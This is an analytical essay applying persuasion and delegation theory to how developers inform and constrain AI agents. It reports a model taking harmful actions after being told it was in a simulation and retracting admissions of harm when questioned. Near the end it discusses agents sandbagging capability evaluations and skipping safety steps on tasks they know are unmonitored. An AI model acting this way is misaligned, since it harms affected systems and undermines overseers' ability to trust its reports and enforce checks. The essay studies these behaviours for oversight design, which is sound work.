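According to the September assessment, when Anthropic showed each tool output from the incident, on its own, to a separate copy of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly read new evidence as real in only 1 percent of its actions. The gap suggests that the model reasoned badly but doesn't prove it. A developer had assured the model that it was in a simulation, and the copies had no such assurance. A good Bayesian who trusted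 the assurance would also have discounted the evidence to some extent.

The change in the model's answers over time is harder to justify. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88 percent of answers. That share fell to around 15 percent after about 180 more actions, and later almost to zero. It should have risen, because the evidence mostly pointed to a real environment. The share also jumped back to about 40 percent after the system replaced the earlier transcript with a summary, which should not have changed the model's view of the facts so much.

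The model's answers also depended on who would read them. It acknowledged possible harm 13 percent of the time when asked ordinary follow-up questions, but 27 percent of the time when told that the question was private. When the researchers asked why it was continuing after it had admitted some chance of harm, it withdrew the admission in 56 percent of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7 percent. A developer therefore can't find out how an agent has understood a message just by asking it.

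The incidents and Baek and colleagues' experiments suggest that models more readily accept a statement that a situation is simulated than one that it is real. This conclusion is tentative because the evidence comes from very different settings. If it holds, honestly telling a model that a situation is real would require more support than honestly telling it that the situation is a test, whatever the developer's honesty policy.

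In Anthropic's simulated version of the incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for the older Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. This is closer to what the theory assumes, since their actions at least agreed with their stated beliefs. But a false belief that they were in a simulation could still lead them to do real damage.

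### When an agent has to learn the rule from examples

If a model doesn't believe the developer's account of what a message means, the developer could show it past tasks, along with the message sent for each task and how serious the task turned out to be. Most research on persuading receivers with limited information doesn't cover this case. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) points out that schemes designed to work when the receiver doesn't know the state distribution usually still assume that she knows how the messages depend on the state.

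*Frequentist Persuasion* (Sood and Best, 2025) drops that assumption. Its receiver knows neither the prior nor the rule, doesn't try to work out the sender's motives, and estimates what each message means from a random sample of past cases. As the sample grows, the sender's best signals and payoff approach those in the standard theory, but with small samples they can be quite different.

Suppose the agent in the ask-first example sees ten past tasks that carried the warning for stakes above 0.6. Such tasks have true average stakes of exactly 0.8, which is the agent's threshold, so the sample average falls below the threshold half the time, and the developer's expected payoff drops from 0.12 to 0.06. If the developer raises the cutoff to about 0.70, the sample average rarely falls below the threshold, and the developer's expected payoff rises to about 0.10. The agent gains too, because the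 warning covers fewer tasks on which it would rather have proceeded.

Sood and Best show the same effect in the courtroom, where a prosecutor has to give a judge with limited data more informative evidence than he would give a perfect Bayesian. The judge can therefore be better off with a limited sample than with an unlimited one. But small samples can also lead to less disclosure, even when the sender and receiver have identical goals. If a state is rare, the receiver may not see enough examples to learn what a separate message for it means, and the sender does better to use one message for both that state and another that calls for a similar action. A developer with only twenty past cases to show its agent might therefore succeed in teaching it two labels but fail to teach it ten.

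## What happens when the developer misjudges the agent's goals or knowledge

To choose a cutoff, a developer needs to know how readily the agent asks and what it already knows about its tasks. The developer will probably get both somewhat wrong. Such errors do the most damage to the signals that would work best if the developer's estimates were correct, though a small change to the cutoff often removes much of the risk.

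### A threshold of 0.81 instead of 0.80

In the ask-first example, the warning for stakes above 0.6 leads the agent to expect stakes of exactly 0.80, which the developer believes is its threshold for asking. If the threshold is really 0.81, the agent ignores the warning and never asks, and the developer's payoff falls from 0.12 to 0. Full disclosure would have given the developer 0.077. Overestimating the threshold does little harm. If it is really 0.70, the agent asks on the same 40 percent of tasks, and the developer gets 0.12 instead of a possible 0.125.

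This fragility comes from optimising the signal. If the agent strictly preferred to ask after a warning, the developer could extend the warning to slightly less serious tasks and the agent would still ask. The developer therefore keeps extending the warning until the agent is indifferent between asking and not asking. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove a general version for receivers with finitely many actions. Under a mild assumption, if the best signal is better for the sender than no signal and one of its messages leaves every state possible, the receiver is indifferent between two actions after that message.

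The developer can protect itself by raising its cutoff. Moving from 0.6 to 0.7 lowers its payoff by only 0.015, to 0.105, and the warning then works for any threshold up to 0.85. If the threshold is either 0.80 or 0.85, 0.7 is the better of the two cutoffs once the chance of the higher threshold exceeds one in eight.

*Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky, 2026) studies a sender who knows the receiver's payoffs only to within a small error. It proves that, with finitely many states and actions, this sender can do nearly as well for almost every receiver as one who knows the payoffs exactly. The sender leaves a safety margin by slightly shifting each belief it induces, so that the receiver strictly prefers the action the sender wants.

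The method fails if no such point exists. Suppose the agent can also try a change on a copy of the data first, and values this exactly half as much as asking. The agent is willing to use the copy only if it expects stakes of exactly 0.8, where all three options are equally good. If the copy is even slightly less attractive, the agent never uses it, whatever the developer tells it. Gradwohl and colleagues argue that such compromises could arise naturally. They also show that no single margin is safe for every problem, so a developer has to work out the margin for its own case.

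Margins also help when the agent is merely erratic. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (2024) assumes that the receiver may take any action that is nearly as good for it as the best one, and evaluates each signal by the action among these that is worst for the sender. Suppose the agent in the ask-first example may take an action that is up to 0.05 worse for it than its best one. Under full disclosure, the developer can count on questions only above 0.85, for a payoff of 0.064. A single warning above 0.7 still guarantees a payoff of 0.105.

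The developer can also misjudge the agent's prior. If the judge in the courtroom example initially puts the probability of guilt at 0.25 instead of 0.3, the result g raises it only to 0.44, and she acquits everyone. *Markov Persuasion Processes with Endogenous Agent Beliefs* (2023) describes work by Kosterina on a sender who knows only the range in which the receiver's prior lies and plans for the worst prior in it. If that range were 0.25 to 0.3, the prosecutor would let one-third of innocent defendants produce g, instead of three-sevenths. He would then win 53 percent of his cases instead of 60.

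### An agent that can find out for itself

An agent with access to files and logs may work out the exact stakes. If it does, it behaves as it would under full disclosure, asking only when the stakes are above 0.8, and the developer's payoff falls from 0.12 to 0.08 whatever warning the developer gives.

The original warning gives the agent a reason to check a task's exact stakes. Asking about every warned task gains it nothing on average, but if it checks the stakes first, it can skip asking about the half of those tasks that fall below its threshold. This is worth 0.05 per warned task, so the agent will check if that gain outweighs the effort of checking. Kamenica and Gentzkow make the same point about their judge, who would gain from even a small amount of further evidence after seeing g.

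A safety margin also weakens the agent's incentive to check. With a cutoff of 0.7, checking is worth only 0.017 per warned task, because fewer of those tasks fall below the agent's threshold. If the act of checking lowers the agent's payoff by 0.02, a cutoff of about 0.69 is enough to prevent it and gives the developer a payoff of 0.107. The developer could also make checking harder, for instance by keeping the ratings out of files the agent can read.

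If the developer knows roughly what else the agent may learn, it can include this in the value function. Kamenica and Gentzkow suppose that the receiver privately sees a clue r, which has probability χ(r | ω) in state ω. Her action then depends on the clue as well as on the belief μ that the sender's message would produce by itself. The sender's expected payoff becomes

V(μ) = Σ v(â(μ, r), ω) χ(r | ω) μ(ω),

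where the sum runs over all states and clues. The developer can draw a string over the graph of this new V, as before. The same step works if the agent's preferences are private, or if it gathers information after reading the message.

Averaging over clues tends to smooth out the jumps in V, so the best signal does not have to leave the agent indifferent. In the earlier example with a known distribution of thresholds, the developer does not rely on any single threshold. If every threshold turns out to be 0.01 higher than expected, the share of tasks with a question falls only from 52.6 to 51.4 percent.

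A better-informed agent is not always harder to persuade. *Optimal Information Disclosure* (Kolotilin, 2011) gives the example of a school that grades students for an employer who also interviews them. Similarly, suppose that 20 percent of an AI agent's tasks are high-stakes, and that the agent asks whenever it thinks high stakes are at least as likely as low. The agent also sees a clue of known accuracy, and the developer wants it to ask every time.

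With a useless clue, the developer can get the agent to ask questions on 40 percent of tasks. This share falls to 28 percent as the clue's accuracy rises to 71 percent, because the warning must be strong enough to outweigh a reassuring clue. Beyond that point, the developer does better to persuade only agents whose clue is alarming. The more accurate an alarming clue is, the less persuasion the agent needs, so the share rises again, to 32 percent at an accuracy of 80 percent. At that accuracy, the developer says nothing and relies on the clue. The share then falls as accuracy increases further, reaching 20 percent when the clue is perfect.

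More knowledge can also lower the agent's own payoff. If asking a question is worth 1 to the agent on a high-stakes task and −1 on a low-stakes one, its average payoff drops from about 0.12 to zero when the accuracy of its knowledge passes 71 percent and the developer switches to weaker warnings.

### One signal for agents with different clues

The developer usually cannot see which clue the agent found, so the same signal has to work whether the clue was alarming or reassuring. *The Interval Structure of Optimal Disclosure* (Guo and Shmaya, 2017) describes a theorist who tries to persuade his department chair to hire a candidate about whom the chair has private information. The numbers in that example can also be applied to an agent. A task's stakes are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the agent asks a question if it expects them to be at least 0.75. The probability that its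 clue is alarming equals the stakes, so a task with stakes of 0.9 looks alarming 90 percent of the time. The developer wants the agent to ask a question on every task.

| Policy | Tasks on which the agent asks |
|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 25% |
| One warning above 0.625, which persuades every agent | 37.5% |
| One warning above 0.42, which persuades only alarmed agents | 41% |
| Best signal | 45% |

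The best signal uses two warnings. The stronger one covers stakes from 0.66 to 0.88 and persuades the agent whatever its clue. The weaker one covers stakes from 0.45 to 0.66 and those above 0.88, and persuades the agent only if its clue was alarming. A reassured agent thinks very high stakes are unlikely, so including them in the stronger warning would do little to persuade it. But an alarmed agent finds them quite likely, so including them in the weaker warning lets the developer extend that warning to many less serious tasks and still persuade the agent.

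The agent still asks when the stakes fall within an interval. A reassured agent asks when they are between 0.66 and 0.88, and an alarmed one asks whenever they are above 0.45. Guo and Shmaya prove that the best signal always has this nested structure if alarming clues become relatively more likely as the stakes rise, the sender and receiver share a prior, and the sender always wants acceptance. Their more general version still assumes that the sender values acceptance in every state, so it doesn't cover a developer that would rather not receive questions about trivial tasks.

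In the best signal, a message need not cover a single interval of stakes. Here the weaker warning covers middling stakes and the most dangerous ones but not those between, and the agent goes ahead without asking on about 6 percent of tasks above 0.88. The best signal that uses only intervals is a single warning above 0.42. It avoids this grouping, but the agent asks about 9 percent fewer questions than under the best signal. When the agent's clue is weaker, an interval signal does as well as any other. If the chance of an alarming clue rises from about 26 percent at the lowest stakes to 74 percent at the highest, or by less, the best signal of any kind is a single warning that persuades every agent to ask.

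Guo and Shmaya also find that the developer would gain nothing by asking the agent which clue it saw and then using a different rule for each answer. This result depends on the agent having only two options. Candogan and Strack (2021), in *Optimal Disclosure of Information to Privately Informed Agents*, allow more options and let the agent's private information concern its preferences. They assume that payoffs are linear in the state. The developer asks the agent for its preferences and then sends a message under a rule chosen for that answer. The rules must make it worthwhile for the agent to answer honestly.

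Candogan and Strack show that the best rule for each type can always be a laminar partition. Each message has a shortest interval that contains all the states in which it is sent, and a rule is laminar if any two of these intervals are either nested or do not overlap. Ordinary interval signals are laminar. So is the grading rule of the school that gave an A to its best and worst students, because the B range lies inside the A range. For a single agent, each state is either revealed or lies in an interval that uses at most two more messages than there are types.

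The types' actions no longer have to be nested. Candogan and Strack give an example of a seller who controls what a buyer learns about a product's quality. The buyer's taste is low, medium or high, and he can buy up to two units. At some quality levels, low-taste and high-taste buyers buy two units while medium-taste buyers buy one. Low-taste buyers buy nothing when quality is highest or lowest. The seller's messages to them group very good products with very bad ones, which makes it less attractive for other buyers to pretend to have low taste.

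A designer that must send everyone the same messages can get at least the best payoff divided by the number of types, provided its payoff is never negative. In the worst case it gets no more than that, so with three types it could lose two-thirds of the best payoff. A separate messaging rule for each type might therefore help a developer whose agent can proceed, make a backup or ask. But each agent must see only the message for the type it reported, and agents could share their messages with each other.

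### Planning for the worst

A developer may have a reasonable guess about what the agent can learn without fully trusting that guess. *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best* (Dworczak and Pavan, 2022) proposes a two-stage rule. The sender first keeps only the signals that do best in the worst case, when the receiver gets whatever extra information would hurt the sender most. The sender then picks the one among these that does best if the guess is right.

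In the ask-first example, an agent that learns a little on its own can leave the developer worse off than one that learns everything. Suppose a log file flags the most serious 1 percent of tasks. If the agent gets the warning for stakes above 0.6 but sees no flag, it knows that the stakes are between 0.6 and 0.99. Their expected value is then 0.795, which is too low for the agent to ask. It asks only about the flagged tasks, and the developer's payoff drops to 0.005, compared with 0.08 from a fully informed agent.

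| Cutoff for the warning | Highest threshold at which it works | Payoff with no extra information | Payoff with the most damaging extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.105 | 0.045 |
| 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.094 | 0.064 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The last two columns assume a threshold of 0.8. No signal can guarantee more than 0.08, because the agent might learn the exact stakes. A signal guarantees 0.08 only if it never uses the same message for stakes above and below 0.8. Dworczak and Pavan find more generally that robustness can require the sender to separate certain states and that, in a qualified sense, it calls for more disclosure. In this example, though, an interval signal that reports only whether the stakes exceed 0.8 is enough, and all the signals that pass the first stage are equally good at the second.

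The same cutoff protects the developer if it knows only that the agent's threshold is between 0.8 and 0.9. A warning above 0.8 guarantees a payoff of 0.08. No signal can guarantee more, because 0.08 is the most the developer could get from an agent with a threshold of 0.9. Full disclosure guarantees only 0.045. A developer that plans for the worst case about the agent's goals can therefore do better by pooling, with a large enough margin, than by disclosing everything.

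*An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (2026) gives an axiomatic basis for this kind of caution, in which the sender judges each signal by the worst way it might turn out in practice. In the ask-first example, the cautious choice reduces the developer's payoff by a third compared with what it would get if its guess were right. That is a large loss for a developer that controls the agent's tools and can check which files reveal the stakes.

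### Limiting regret

A developer who plans for the worst case can also give up a large gain to avoid a trivial loss. In an example from Gradwohl and colleagues, a job candidate is equally likely to be qualified or unqualified and decides what her references will reveal. A short contract is worth 0.1 to her and a long one is worth 1. The employer offers a long contract only if he is sure she is qualified, and he may not offer one even then. Under the worst-case rule, she chooses vague references that get her a short contract two-thirds of the time, for an expected payoff of 0.067. Revealing the truth would guarantee her an expected payoff of at least 0.05 and might raise it to 0.5.

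Regret is how much more the sender could have got if it had known the receiver's payoffs. A sender that minimises the largest possible regret would not choose the vague references, because the candidate could lose more than 0.4 with them but at most 0.017 with the truth.

*Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021) applies this criterion to a sender who always wants the receiver to accept. Suppose a developer wants the agent to ask a question on every task, but knows only that the agent finds questions more worthwhile as the stakes rise. The stakes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let x be the lowest cutoff for which a warning that the stakes exceed it would make the agent ask. A developer that knew x would get questions on a share 1 − x of tasks.

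For each task, the regret-minimising developer draws a random cutoff y between 0 and 0.632, with density 1/(1 − y). It tells the agent the cutoff and whether the task is above it. The agent asks if y is at least x and the task is above y. A task is above y with probability 1 − y, which cancels the density, so for any x up to 0.632 the agent asks on a share 0.632 − x of tasks. That share is 0.368, or 1/e, less than the developer could have got by knowing x. If x is above 0.632, the agent never asks, but the regret is smaller. Babichenko and colleagues prove that no signal has a lower maximum regret.

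With either full disclosure or silence, the developer can lose nearly all the questions it could have had. The best fixed cutoff is 0.5, with regret of up to 0.5. The best rule therefore still pools the most serious tasks, but it draws the cutoff at random instead of fixing it. The developer could make this rule easy to audit by recording each cutoff before rating the task.

A regret of 0.368 is a modest guarantee. An agent that needs a cutoff of 0.6 would ask on only 3 percent of tasks, whereas a developer who knew this could have got it to ask on 40 percent. Even a developer who knew the threshold only roughly would do much better than the guarantee by adding a safety margin.

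A developer who doesn't know which tasks the agent finds more worrying can guarantee almost nothing. Babichenko and colleagues prove that with n states, the developer's maximum regret is at least 1 − 2/√n, which is 0.8 for a scale with 100 levels of harm. The agent might ask only if it thinks one particular level is likely enough, and the developer wouldn't know which level to include in its warning. A developer should therefore test whether the agent becomes more willing to ask as the stakes rise before estimating its exact threshold.

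## Disclosure compared with permissions and retraining

A prosecutor has to rely on evidence because he cannot change the judge's values or forbid her to acquit. A developer, however, can retrain its agent and restrict its actions. If either works well, the developer has little reason to limit what it tells the agent.

Eric Neyman made the first half of this objection in May 2022 on the forum LessWrong. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, had asked whether Bayesian persuasion could help people learn from AI systems that might also manipulate them, with the AI as sender and a human as receiver. Neyman doubted that the framework was right, "because we get to choose the AI's reward function". A developer that wants the AI to reveal the state can penalise it heavily for refusing. Neyman thought it would be much harder to make the AI report truthfully, which the theory assumes.

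The objection also applies when the AI is the receiver. In the ask-first example with stakes spread evenly from 0 to 1, the developer wants the agent to ask whenever the stakes exceed 0.5, but the agent asks only if it expects them to be at least 0.8. If the developer could train that threshold down to 0.5, it could tell the agent everything and get the full payoff of 0.125. But Bergemann and colleagues assume that a designer knows neither what an AI agent wants nor everything it can do. A developer may be able to shift the threshold but not set it to exactly 0.5.

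### What the developer can enforce

The other half of the objection concerns permissions. In the ask-first example, the developer gains nothing from a blanket rule. If the developer requires the agent to ask every time, the gains from useful questions cancel the losses from needless ones, and the developer's payoff is 0. If the developer never requires the agent to ask and says nothing about the stakes, the agent never asks, and the payoff is again 0.

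A rule that depends on the stakes does much better. If the developer can block every task rated above 0.5 until a human approves it, the developer's payoff is 0.125, compared with 0.12 from the best warning. Persuasion is useful only where the developer cannot enforce actions that depend on the state.

Bergemann and colleagues make a similar point about rewards, which can depend only on what the designer can measure. A designer that can measure both the action and the state exactly can attach a reward to every combination and get its ideal outcome. If it can measure only the action, it has to apply the same rewards in every state. If it can measure neither, rewards are useless.

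A developer may know the stakes in advance and still be unable to make the agent's action depend on them. The developer can label a database once, but to block dangerous changes it must add a check to every tool that could make them. It can also require the agent to ask a question, but may be unable to tell whether the agent asked about what mattered.

Partial enforcement can make a warning less effective. Suppose an automatic check forces the agent to ask a question whenever the stakes exceed 0.9, and the agent knows this. Its own choice now matters only below 0.9, so the developer can no longer use the most dangerous tasks to raise the average stakes behind the warning. The developer has to raise the warning's cutoff from 0.6 to 0.7, which reduces its payoff from 0.12 to 0.105. A check that forced questions between 0.5 and 0.6 would instead add the questions that the warning cannot produce,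 bringing the payoff to 0.125. The check on the most dangerous tasks is still useful as insurance, because it gives the developer 0.045 even if the agent ignores every warning.

### How choosing intervals resembles choosing permissions

Economists call the design of permissions the delegation problem. A principal commits to a set of permitted decisions, and an agent who knows the state picks one of them. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2019), in *Persuasion Meets Delegation*, prove that, under fairly general conditions, every delegation problem has an equivalent persuasion problem, in which the principal chooses an interval signal instead, and that the same set of numbers solves both.

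The proof uses a menu of tests. Suppose the developer in the ask-first example sends no warning but offers the agent several automatic checks, of which it may run one. A check with cutoff y reports only whether the stakes are at least y. The menu always includes cutoffs 0 and 1, which reveal nothing and amount to asking every time and never asking, respectively.

The agent's choice of a check is a delegated decision. It will ask when the check reports stakes of at least y, because running a check and ignoring the result is no better than choosing 0 or 1. The agent is therefore choosing a number y from a permitted set. The tasks above y make up a share 1 − y of the total, and their stakes average (1 + y)/2, so the agent's payoff is

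(1 − y) × ((1 + y)/2 − 0.8).

The developer's payoff is the same expression with 0.5 in place of 0.8.

The menu also defines an interval signal, because the permitted cutoffs divide the scale into intervals. If the developer told the agent which interval contained the stakes, the agent would ask in every interval above the cutoff it would have picked from the menu. Its behaviour and both payoffs are therefore the same under the menu and the signal.

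| Permitted cutoffs | Agent's choice | Developer's payoff | Equivalent signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | No disclosure |
| 0, 0.5 and 1 | 1 | 0 | One warning above 0.5 |
| 0, 0.6 and 1 | 0.6 | 0.12 | One warning above 0.6 |
| Everything from 0 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | Full disclosure |

The agent's favourite cutoff is 0.8. It rejects a cutoff of 0.5 because that would give it −0.025, while never asking gives it 0. A cutoff of 0.6 also gives it 0, and the agent breaks the tie in the developer's favour. Pooling the stakes above 0.6 therefore has the same effect as removing the agent's favourite option from the menu.

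For the general translation, let the agent also have a private type t, such as its threshold, and let u(s, t) be its payoff from asking when the stakes are s. In the delegation problem, the agent knows t and chooses a decision y, which gives it a payoff of ∫ u(s, t) ds from y to 1. In the persuasion problem, the agent chooses a cutoff z and asks if its type is at most z. Its payoff when the stakes are s is ∫ u(s, t) dt from 0 to z. The stakes are therefore the decision in delegation and the state in persuasion, while the type is the state in delegation and sets the decision in persuasion. The developer's payoff translates in the same way.

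This explains why upper censorship resembles a price cap. In the earlier example where agents' thresholds clustered around 0.5, the best signal revealed stakes below 0.25 and pooled the rest. The equivalent permission rule allows every cutoff up to 0.25, and also 1. Agents with thresholds below 0.25 choose their preferred cutoff, those with thresholds from 0.25 to 0.625 choose 0.25, and the others choose 1, so they never ask. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk find the same pattern when a regulator limits the prices of a monopolist that privately knows its costs. If demand is linear and the distribution of costs has a single peak, the regulator should cap the price. A low-cost firm then charges its preferred price, a firm with middling costs charges the cap, and a firm with costs above the cap shuts down.

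The equivalence requires that the developer commit to its rule and use only interval signals, and that the permitted set include both extremes. In the main theorem, the agent's gain from asking must also vary continuously, rising with the stakes and falling with the agent's threshold. A more general version relaxes this last condition and requires, roughly, that the agent never switch from asking back to proceeding as the stakes rise. That version covers both the table above, where the agent has only one possible threshold, and the courtroom, where the permitted set is 0, 0.4 and 1. If the prosecutor lines up all the defendants with the innocent ones first, a cutoff of 0.4 acquits the first 40 percent and convicts the rest.

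The theorem also does not imply that a developer can swap information for permissions with the same agent, because the two problems it pairs have different payoffs. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk describe an agent that wants to match its action to a state spread evenly from 0 to 1. If it learns only whether the state is above 1/3, it chooses 2/3 when it is and 1/6 when it isn't. If it knows the exact state but may choose only 1/6 or 2/3, it switches at 5/12, halfway between the two actions.

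The developer can carry general results over from disclosure to permissions. *The comparative statics of persuasion* applies its condition for disclosure to delegation and finds that when a constant disagreement between principal and agent shrinks, the principal never does best by allowing strictly less discretion. Showing that discretion increases requires further assumptions, including one about how the agent's private information is distributed.

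### Where a cap does better than a signal

When an agent has many options, permissions can reduce losses that information cannot. Suppose a developer wants an agent to spend an amount ω on each task, where ω is spread evenly from 0 to 1, but the agent always wants to spend 0.25 more. The developer's loss is the square of the difference between actual spending and ω. No signal can reduce the loss from this constant offset, so the developer's best signal is full disclosure, which gives an average loss of 0.063. Adding a spending cap can lower the average loss to 0.042.

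| What the agent knows | Developer's loss, no cap | Developer's loss, best cap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about ω | 0.146 | 0.083 (cap at 0.5) |
| The exact ω | 0.063 | 0.042 (cap at 0.75) |

The cap of 0.75 binds on the more expensive half of tasks. It stops the agent from overspending on many of them but makes it spend too little on the most expensive ones. With the best cap in each row, information is worth half as much to the developer as without a cap, but information still halves the loss.

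In the ask-first example, the agent can only ask or proceed, so there is no range of actions for a permission to cap. The warning therefore works better than every permission that does not depend on the stakes.

### Using evaluations to set the cap

To choose a cap of 0.75, the developer must know that the agent overspends by 0.25. Bergemann and colleagues find that the best cap for a known offset b is 1 − b, as long as the agent can spend that much. They then ask whether a designer who does not know the offset can use evaluations to set the cap. AI companies already base deployment decisions on capability evaluations, which gives a capable agent a reason to underperform if a lower score would lead to looser limits.

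Suppose an agent is equally likely to be weak or strong. The weak type can spend at most 0.8 and overspends by 0.1, while the strong type can spend any amount and overspends by 0.3. The developer wants to cap the weak type at 0.8 and the strong type at 0.7. But the strong type can get the looser cap by failing the evaluation on purpose, so the evaluation doesn't help, and the developer can do no better than a common cap of about 0.78.

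With the two offsets swapped, the developer wants to cap the weak type at 0.7 and the strong type at 0.9. The strong type now has no reason to hide its ability, and the weak type cannot fake it, so the evaluation works as well as if the developer knew each agent's type.

Bergemann and colleagues prove that this holds more generally in their model. Evaluations let the designer do as well as it would with full knowledge of each agent if more capable agents are less biased, but offer no improvement over the best common cap if more capable agents are more biased. When bias rises over some range of capability and falls over another, the designer can separate some agents but has to treat others alike. These results assume that the designer knows how bias varies with capability, which is one of the harder things for a developer to learn about its agents.

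When all agents are equally capable and only their bias is uncertain, a single cap does as well as any menu of permissions, provided that the possible biases are not too large. If the bias averages b̄ and has variance σ², the best cap is

1 − √(b̄² + σ²).

An agent known to overspend by 0.2 should get a cap of 0.8. If it is equally likely to overspend by 0 or 0.4, the average is the same, but the cap should be about 0.72. Uncertainty about an agent's goals therefore tightens the cap, just as a larger average bias does. Bergemann and colleagues also show that, under the best cap, reducing either the average bias or the uncertainty makes reducing the other more valuable.

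### Retraining and information

Retraining can make careful disclosure more or less worthwhile, depending on how far apart the developer and the agent are initially. In the ask-first example, suppose retraining lowers the agent's threshold by 0.1.

| Change in the threshold | Developer's gain under full disclosure | Developer's gain with the best warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 0.8 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
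| 0.8 to 0.7 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| 0.7 to 0.6 | 0.015 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.5 | 0.005 | 0 |

For a very reluctant agent, retraining is worth slightly more to a developer that also chooses its warnings well. Below a threshold of 0.75, the right warning already gets that developer everything it wants, so further retraining adds nothing. Further retraining still has value for a developer that prefers to disclose everything.

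In *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management*, Ozbek (2026) studies this kind of interaction for a principal who can pay both for information and for measures that reduce an agent's bias. Ozbek's examples are human organisations, such as a bank that can buy better credit-scoring data or train its loan officers to be more careful. The paper does not discuss AI, so applying its results to retraining an AI agent is an interpretation.

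The model has two states and two actions. The agent takes the second action if it believes the first state is likely enough, and the principal can pay to lower that threshold. Ozbek shows that the principal should either leave the agent's bias alone or reduce it just enough to change the action, since reducing it further costs more without changing what the agent does.

Disclosure and bias reduction are substitutes when bias is easy enough to reduce that the principal can correct the agent's choice at most beliefs, because precise information then adds little. They are complements when the agent would fail to act on good information without some correction. For signals that differ only in precision, Ozbek shows that, under a technical condition, making bias easier to reduce leads the principal to inform the agent more if the gain from that change is larger on average under more precise signals,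 and less if it is smaller.

Both patterns appear in one of Ozbek's numerical examples. The agent starts with a belief of 0.5 and has a threshold of 0.7 for acting, which the principal can lower to as little as 0.3. When the cost parameter for bias reduction is very high, the principal uses neither tool. Below about 4.03, it uses both, sending a slightly informative signal and reducing the agent's bias only after the more alarming message. Below about 0.92, it uses only bias reduction. A developer whose retraining methods steadily improved might likewise find disclosure rules more useful for a while and then less so.

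In Ozbek's main model, the principal chooses how much to reduce the bias after each message. This is closer to adding an instruction for a particular task than to retraining, which usually happens before deployment and affects the agent's response to every message. Ozbek also considers a single correction chosen in advance and proves that the principal never does better with it. The principal usually does worse if different messages call for different corrections.

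### When later permissions depend on what the developer reveals

Developers can also loosen or tighten permissions as an agent builds up a record. In Tian's model, the designer monitors an agent over many periods, decides how much of the evidence to make public, and bases later permissions and rewards on what is public. Better monitoring never hurts the designer, who can discard the extra detail, but making all the evidence public can.

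Tian proves this with an investment example similar to the courtroom one. Two states are equally likely, and investing gives the agent −1 in the bad state and, say, 0.5 in the good one. The designer always wants the agent to invest. If the designer reveals the state, the agent invests half the time. If the designer instead recommends investing every time in the good state and half the time in the bad one, the agent invests 75 percent of the time. The rewards stay fixed, so the gain comes purely from persuasion.

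In joint design, the disclosure rule can also change how much the agent gains by misbehaving now. Tian shows that a designer can choose the disclosure rule separately from current incentives only if the choice never affects the difference in future payoff between behaving as instructed and any possible deviation.

Suppose an agent gains 0.1 by skipping a safety step but loses permissions worth 0.3 to it if the developer publishes a finding that it did so. If monitoring detects half of all skipped steps and the developer publishes every finding, the expected loss from skipping is 0.15, so the agent does the step. If the developer publishes only half of the findings, the expected loss falls to 0.075, so the agent skips the step.

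Telling the agent more before it acts can have the opposite effect. Suppose the developer monitors half of all tasks and catches every skipped step on those. An agent that doesn't know which tasks are monitored again expects to lose 0.15 by skipping the step, so it never does. If the developer tells the agent which tasks are monitored, it skips the step on all the others. The developer would then have to monitor every task to prevent skipping, compared with slightly more than a third of tasks when the agent doesn't know which ones are monitored.
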